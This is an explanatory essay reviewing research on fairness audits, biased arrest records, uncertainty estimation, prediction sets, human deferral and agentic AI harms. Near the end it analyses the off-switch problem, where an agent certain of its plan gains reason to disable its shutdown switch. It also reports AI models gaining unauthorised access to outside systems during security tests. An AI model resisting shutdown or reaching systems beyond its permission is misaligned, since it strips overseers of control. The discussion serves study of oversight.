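A certificate helps outsiders only if they can confirm it. A bank may not want to reveal its model, and its customers may not want to tell the bank their race, even though comparing outcomes by race requires that information.

*Blind Justice* (2018), by Niki Kilbertus, Weller and others, addressed the customers' side with secure computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. In a simplified version, each applicant has a secret number, 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A woman picks a random number below 1,000, say 640, and gives it to the bank. She gives 361 to a regulator. Dropping the thousands from the sum, 1,001, leaves her secret 1, but either number alone looks random. The bank and the regulator each add up the numbers they hold for the approved applicants. When they combine their totals and drop the thousands,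 they get the number of women approved without learning who they are. The paper used more elaborate calculations of this kind to check a model for fairness and to train a fair one. The protection fails if the bank and the regulator secretly share the individual numbers.

*Confidential-PROFITT* (2023), also on Weller's list, describes a method that protects the company's confidentiality. It applies to decision trees, models that sort cases through a series of questions. The company proves that it trained the tree by a procedure that limits how closely each question can track a sensitive attribute. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the auditor sees neither the tree nor the training data. Neither method can show that the data were accurate or that the company chose a sensible definition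 of fairness.

Much of the risk from the leading AI companies depends on how they behave, which no proof about a single model covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine these companies in depth, with secure access to confidential information. Weller is one of more than forty authors, and the paper notes that they do not all endorse every claim. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally, and how it makes decisions about safety.

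The paper defines four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. It calls for the most advanced companies to soon reach the second, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

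An audit can go out of date within days as a model changes, so the paper proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. It also calls for rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms.

The case for outside access is strong, since the public cannot interpret confidential technical details and companies have reasons to judge themselves favourably. But an audit moves much of the trust from the company to the auditor, who may depend on the company for fees. Several authors also work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from the plan. The proposed second level needs no new technology, so it is a reasonable test of whether companies are willing to be checked.

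### When the records are biased

A more basic objection to nearly all of these checks is that they take the records as given, and a model can treat everyone consistently according to unfair records. Speicher and colleagues assume that the outcome in the data is the one each person deserves. In criminal justice, one of the fellowship's two settings, that outcome is usually an arrest. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the chance of arrest differs between groups.

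Suppose two groups each have 100 arrests for drug use, but police arrest one group for 10% of its offences and the other for 5%. The first group therefore committed about 1,000 offences and the second about 2,000. A tool that gives both groups the same risk score looks fair if we compare their arrests, but it is unfair given how many offences each group committed.

Zilka, Fogliato, Weller and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of this effect in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. They sampled 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores that four tools in current use would give them. First they compared the scores of Black and white people of the same sex with similar ages and arrest records. Then they estimated how often each group's offences lead to arrest, using national surveys in which people report their own drug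 use and drunk driving or describe crimes against them. They divided arrests by that rate to estimate total offences. Within each group, they randomly assigned the offences that hadn't led to arrest, giving more to people who already had arrests of the same kind, and repeated the comparison.

The table shows how much higher the scores of Black people were, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
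|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.76 | 10.72 |

On the first tool's 1-to-6 scale, the larger gap is about a third of a point. That is small for one person, but it could push someone near a threshold over it.

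The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the arrest rates are national and Harris County's may differ. The main results also assign all the estimated offences to people who already have an arrest record. When the team estimated this group's share from data instead, the gaps were generally slightly smaller, but they remained under every setting the team tried. The direction of the gaps is therefore much more certain than their size. The results for Hispanic people were unstable because the survey of crime victims lacked the necessary data.

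The finding also makes the survey of what people consider fair harder to interpret. About 94% of respondents accepted the use of a defendant's own criminal history, which unequal policing distorts. They might have answered differently if someone had told them how arrest rates vary.

A certificate of individual fairness would not reveal the problem either, because two people with the same behaviour but different arrest records would count as dissimilar unless the definition of similarity accounted for differences in policing.

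Testing models is still useful here because a tool's design matters even when its data are biased. The records were the same for all four tools, yet one gap was more than twice as large as another. The tool for violent crime had a smaller gap than its companion for any crime, probably because drug arrests affect it less. Zilka and colleagues recommend that designers give less weight to arrests for offences where enforcement varies most between groups, such as drug possession, and test each tool against local policing. Repeating the comparison could show whether the change in weighting works.

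The comparison could not show what the change does in court, where judges may ignore the score. An earlier study that the team cites found that incarceration and crime rates did not change when judges in Virginia adopted a tool. The comparison also requires access to the formula, so the team could not include COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

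## Measuring uncertainty and sharing decisions with people

A certificate covers only the range of inputs that somebody chose to check. For other inputs, people need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and its confidence score can be a poor guide. Weller told the Windsor audience that, in the panda example, the network was 58% confident when it correctly identified the panda and 99% confident when it mistook the altered image for a gibbon.

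### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers should report a model's uncertainty alongside any explanation. An explanation gives reasons for a prediction, but it may not show that the model lacks the information to make a reliable one. The paper's main example is a tool that estimates a patient's chance of having breast cancer. The estimate can be uncertain because a medical test is unreliable, so that some patients with identical results have cancer and others don't. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a better test might reduce it, but more records of the same kind would not. Estimates for young patients can also be uncertain because few of them were in the training data. Data on more young patients would reduce this epistemic uncertainty.

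One way to separate the two is to train several models for the same task and compare their answers. Suppose all of them give one patient a 50% chance of cancer. They agree that the available facts do not settle the matter. For a second patient, half the models say 5% and half say 95%. The average is again 50%, but the disagreement suggests that the models had too little data on such patients. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 1 bit for an even chance and about 0.29 bits for a chance of 5% or 95%, which gives:

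total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the models + disagreement between them

first patient: 1 = 1 + 0

second patient: 1 = 0.29 + 0.71

The second patient's result shows that developers need to collect more data. If the disagreement is concentrated in one group, the model may also treat that group worse.

These figures are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the patients it gives an 80% chance of cancer actually have it. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a tool that gave every patient the population's average rate would be calibrated but useless for telling which patients have cancer. A hospital can use good probabilities to work out when to act. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should raise the alarm whenever the probability of cancer, p, satisfies 100 × p > 1 − p, which is true when p is above about 1%.

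People also have to understand the numbers. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of Americans and Germans could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk. Words can be misunderstood too, as when readers of a climate report took "very likely" to mean about 60% and its authors meant more than 90%. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving words and figures together, and stating the chance of both the good and the bad outcome. Their paper mostly reviews other people's research, and it leaves open how uncertainty estimates affect trust.

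### Finding what makes a model unsure

A doctor who learns that a model is unsure about a patient may want to know which facts are responsible. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed a method that looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model more certain. It needs a second network, which compresses each input into a short code and can rebuild the input from that code. CLUE starts with the code for the uncertain input and adjusts it step by step to lower a score:

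score = the model's uncertainty about the rebuilt input + the distance between the rebuilt input and the original

It then highlights what changed. For a badly written digit, this might be the lower part of a stroke. The search runs over codes because the second network has learned to produce realistic inputs from them. Changing the pixels directly instead can make the model confident about something that looks like noise.

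In a test of whether CLUE helps people, participants saw one case the model was unsure about and one it was sure about, then predicted whether it would be sure about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had produced the second case, and about 62% when another person had picked it or the team had drawn it at random. When the second case came from changing the inputs directly, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

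Each version had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, so the result is weak evidence about doctors or loan applicants. The method also depends on the second network. When that network was too simple, CLUE made changes unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction is an established technique for turning a model's output into a prediction set. Suppose developers want the set to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and have 99 labelled photographs that the model did not train on. They give each photograph an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set for a new photograph contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. A photograph that the model rates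 as 45% pear, 30% orange and 15% apple gets the set "pear, orange".

The right label for the new photograph also has an error score, which brings the total to 100. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the others, that score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right label.

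This argument assumes that the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. This may no longer be true if a hospital buys a different scanner. The 90% is also an average over cases. If 80 of every 100 cases are easy and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the guarantee would still hold with a rate of only 70% for the 20 hard cases. The true rate for a given cut-off also depends on which cases happened to be held out. It is typically about three percentage points away from 90% with 99 held-out cases, and about one point away with 1,000.

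### Passing a case to a person

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether prediction sets, which list possible labels, help people. They asked 30 online participants to identify what was in 18 small photographs. Half saw the model's single best label for each photograph, and the other half saw a prediction set. The single label was wrong for six photographs, while the sets always contained the right answer.

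Long lists were a problem. With one method, a fifth of the images got more than 15 labels each. The researchers therefore trained a model that could also defer to a person on cases where the person was likely to do better. They removed the deferred cases from the held-out data and calculated the cut-off from the rest. When the model deferred a fifth of cases, the average list for the others shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36. A second experiment, with 60 people and 15 photographs, compared ordinary lists with this scheme.

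| Experiment | Advice | Accuracy | Usefulness, out of 10 | Trust, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single label | 76% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| First | List | 76% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Second | List | 67% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Second | Shorter list or deferral | 76% | 7.9 | 8.0 |

The abstract says that lists improved team performance over single labels, but in the first experiment they only raised people's opinion of the model. In terms of the distinction Weller took from O'Neill, people trusted the model more but did not make better decisions.

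Deferral improved accuracy, but the test favoured it because the ordinary lists for all three deferred photographs lacked the right answer. People who saw those lists picked a wrong answer from them 93% of the time. The survey had told them that the model was "90% sure" of each list. The guarantee does not support that claim for a single image, and a fifth of the lists in this survey lacked the right answer. The reported averages imply that, without the lists, people still identified only about three in ten of the deferred photographs.

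Later studies may have found more benefit in the prediction sets themselves. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites a study titled *Conformal prediction sets improve human decision making*.

### Fitting the help to the person

The deferral scheme relied on general assumptions about what people are good at, but individuals differ. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that starts with no information about a person and learns which kind of help suits them. For each new case, it estimates how likely the person is to make a mistake with each kind of help. One version does this by averaging the person's errors on the most similar earlier cases. Modiste usually picks the kind of help with the lowest estimate, but sometimes tries another to learn more. The person always makes the decision,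 then finds out whether it was right.

The team tested it with 80 online participants. Thirty of them classified 100 pictures of animals, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with the combined opinion of other people. The researchers had corrupted some pictures so that the best kind of help depended on the animal. In this task, participants made significantly fewer errors with the version based on similar cases than with any alternative, including a policy learned from other people.

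The other 50 participants answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. Those using Modiste did better than those working alone, but no better on average than those who always saw the model's answers. Their results varied less from person to person, though, and Modiste often hid the model's answers from people who were good at mathematics, the model's weak subject.

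The first result mainly shows that the tool can find a pattern the researchers put there. The second is closer to ordinary work, but the gain from personalising was small. It would probably be smaller now, because the study used an early language model, and a model that beats almost everyone in every subject leaves little to personalise. Modiste also needs immediate feedback, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. Only five participants tried each version of the tool on the picture task, and only ten on the questions.

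### When people are unsure

Deferral assumes that the person has something reliable to add. The concept-based models described earlier, which let someone correct a feature the model has misread, make the same assumption, and researchers have usually tested them with corrections that are certain and right. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people are unsure. They had 89 people describe two birds each, using 28 features such as wing colour and beak shape. Participants dragged bars to show how likely they thought each option was. If the bird's back was out of view, for example, they could divide the probability among several colours.

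Most people were reasonably calibrated, but they tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much. They often chose exactly 0 or 100, perhaps to save effort. When the researchers fed these answers to concept embedding models, some answers corrected a wrong classification and others made a correct one wrong. Training the models on uncertain labels partly helped, but in simulations too much uncertainty in training did harm. The bird photographs were harder than usual, since the models had already got about half of them wrong.

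An older set of labels for the same birds recorded confidence only as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To use it, the team had to decide what probability "probably" stood for, and the models' accuracy sometimes changed dramatically with the choice. A hospital that lets doctors tick a box marked "unsure" would likewise have to decide what probability "unsure" stood for.

### Relying too much or too little

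In *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) described a range of responses to a system's advice, from accepting whatever it suggests to rejecting it even when it is good. The aim is vigilance, which lies somewhere in between. They suggested that showing a system's confidence, or moving tasks between person and machine as conditions change, may encourage vigilance more than explanations do.

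Two experiments with automated aids cast doubt on whether showing people an aid's confidence helps them. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people did much better after instructions that described simple features of how the aid worked, but seeing a valid measure of its confidence on each case did not help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* states a similar finding in its title. The evidence for deferring tasks to people is better, at least in the photograph experiment, perhaps because deferral removes misleading advice that people would otherwise have to discount.

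In the first of these experiments, how much people said they trusted the aid was also only modestly linked to how often they followed it. Trust ratings like those in the table above are therefore weak evidence of whether people will follow an aid.

### Checking that a model is really unsure

An institution can also misuse uncertainty. A lender that does not want certain customers could set its model to give low confidence scores for them, then send them through a review so slow that they give up. The lender would look cautious and record few refusals. An audit of accuracy could miss this, because the model's predictions for those customers might still be correct.

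*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), which Weller co-wrote, proposed a check based on calibration. The auditor runs the model on cases with known answers and groups them by the confidence the model reports. If the model reports about 60% confidence in one group but gets about 95% of those cases right, the 35-point gap shows that its reported uncertainty is exaggerated. The model fails the audit if the gap in any group exceeds a limit fixed in advance. To keep the model secret, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof (described earlier) that the results come from the model it committed to and that the calculations are correct.

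Checking each group separately matters because only a few customers may be affected. In a test on loan data, the researchers made a model report falsely low confidence for 2% of people. The average gap over everyone rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap was 11 points at the confidence level where those people fell.

The check works only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the affected group. A failed audit is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove bad intent, since models are often poorly calibrated by accident. Computing time is another limit. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan record, or about seven minutes for a thousand records. For a model that estimated age from faces, it took 333 seconds per photograph, or nearly four days for a thousand.

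### Systems that act for themselves

In all these studies a person made the final decision or received the difficult cases. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also with Weller, looked ahead to systems that would need people less. The paper does not draw a line between agents and other software. It describes four traits that give a system more agency, especially in combination:

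- People give it a goal without specifying how to reach it.
- It affects the world with no person in between.
- It behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- It makes decisions that depend on one another, or plans over a long period.

A search engine, for instance, leaves the user to choose and read the papers for a literature review, while a more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but the paper does not count it as an agent because its actions affect only the product it is making.

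Chan and colleagues argued that developers do not fully control agentic systems, even when the software has no bugs, because nobody has spelled out the steps. They expected harms that spread widely or appear late, and a greater concentration of power. They also thought commercial and military incentives would lead people to build these systems anyway. They rejected the objection that calling software an agent excuses its makers, since employers can be liable for harm done by people they hired carelessly. They noted that the most agentic systems were not yet in wide public use. By late 2026, AI agents were routinely doing long software tasks.

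The remedy for the off-switch problem that Weller described in 2018 is to keep the machine unsure what people want. Suppose an agent's only aim is to benefit its user, and it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the user would stop the plan only when it is harmful, letting the user switch the agent off has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

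The result depends on the user's judgement. If the user chooses wrongly in a share e of cases, leaving the switch alone is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 once e exceeds 40%. If the agent is certain that the plan is good, any chance of a mistaken shutdown gives it a reason to disable the switch. The remedy therefore works only if the agent stays unsure and people are right fairly often, and Collins and colleagues give some reason not to assume that people are.

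AI agents have already acted on systems they were not meant to reach. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The incident shows why the second of the four traits matters, since the connection let the models' actions affect systems outside the test. It also supports the view of Chan and colleagues that people remain responsible for what agents do, because the connection was a human mistake. It did not test Weller's idea, which concerns what a machine does when someone tries to stop it.

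The studies of advisory systems partly apply to agents. If people choose a wrong answer from a misleading list 93% of the time, someone who approves an agent's proposed steps may well approve bad ones. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, found that people prefer systems to have less autonomy when work becomes uncertain or irreversible, which fits the case for handing difficult decisions to people.

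But a mistake about one photograph did not affect the next, whereas an agent's errors can build up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36%. An agent's actions also change the situations it meets later, so these may not resemble the held-out cases that a prediction set relies on. Deferral works only if the system stops and asks. Direct evidence on supervising agents has to come from people who use them, such as the software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).
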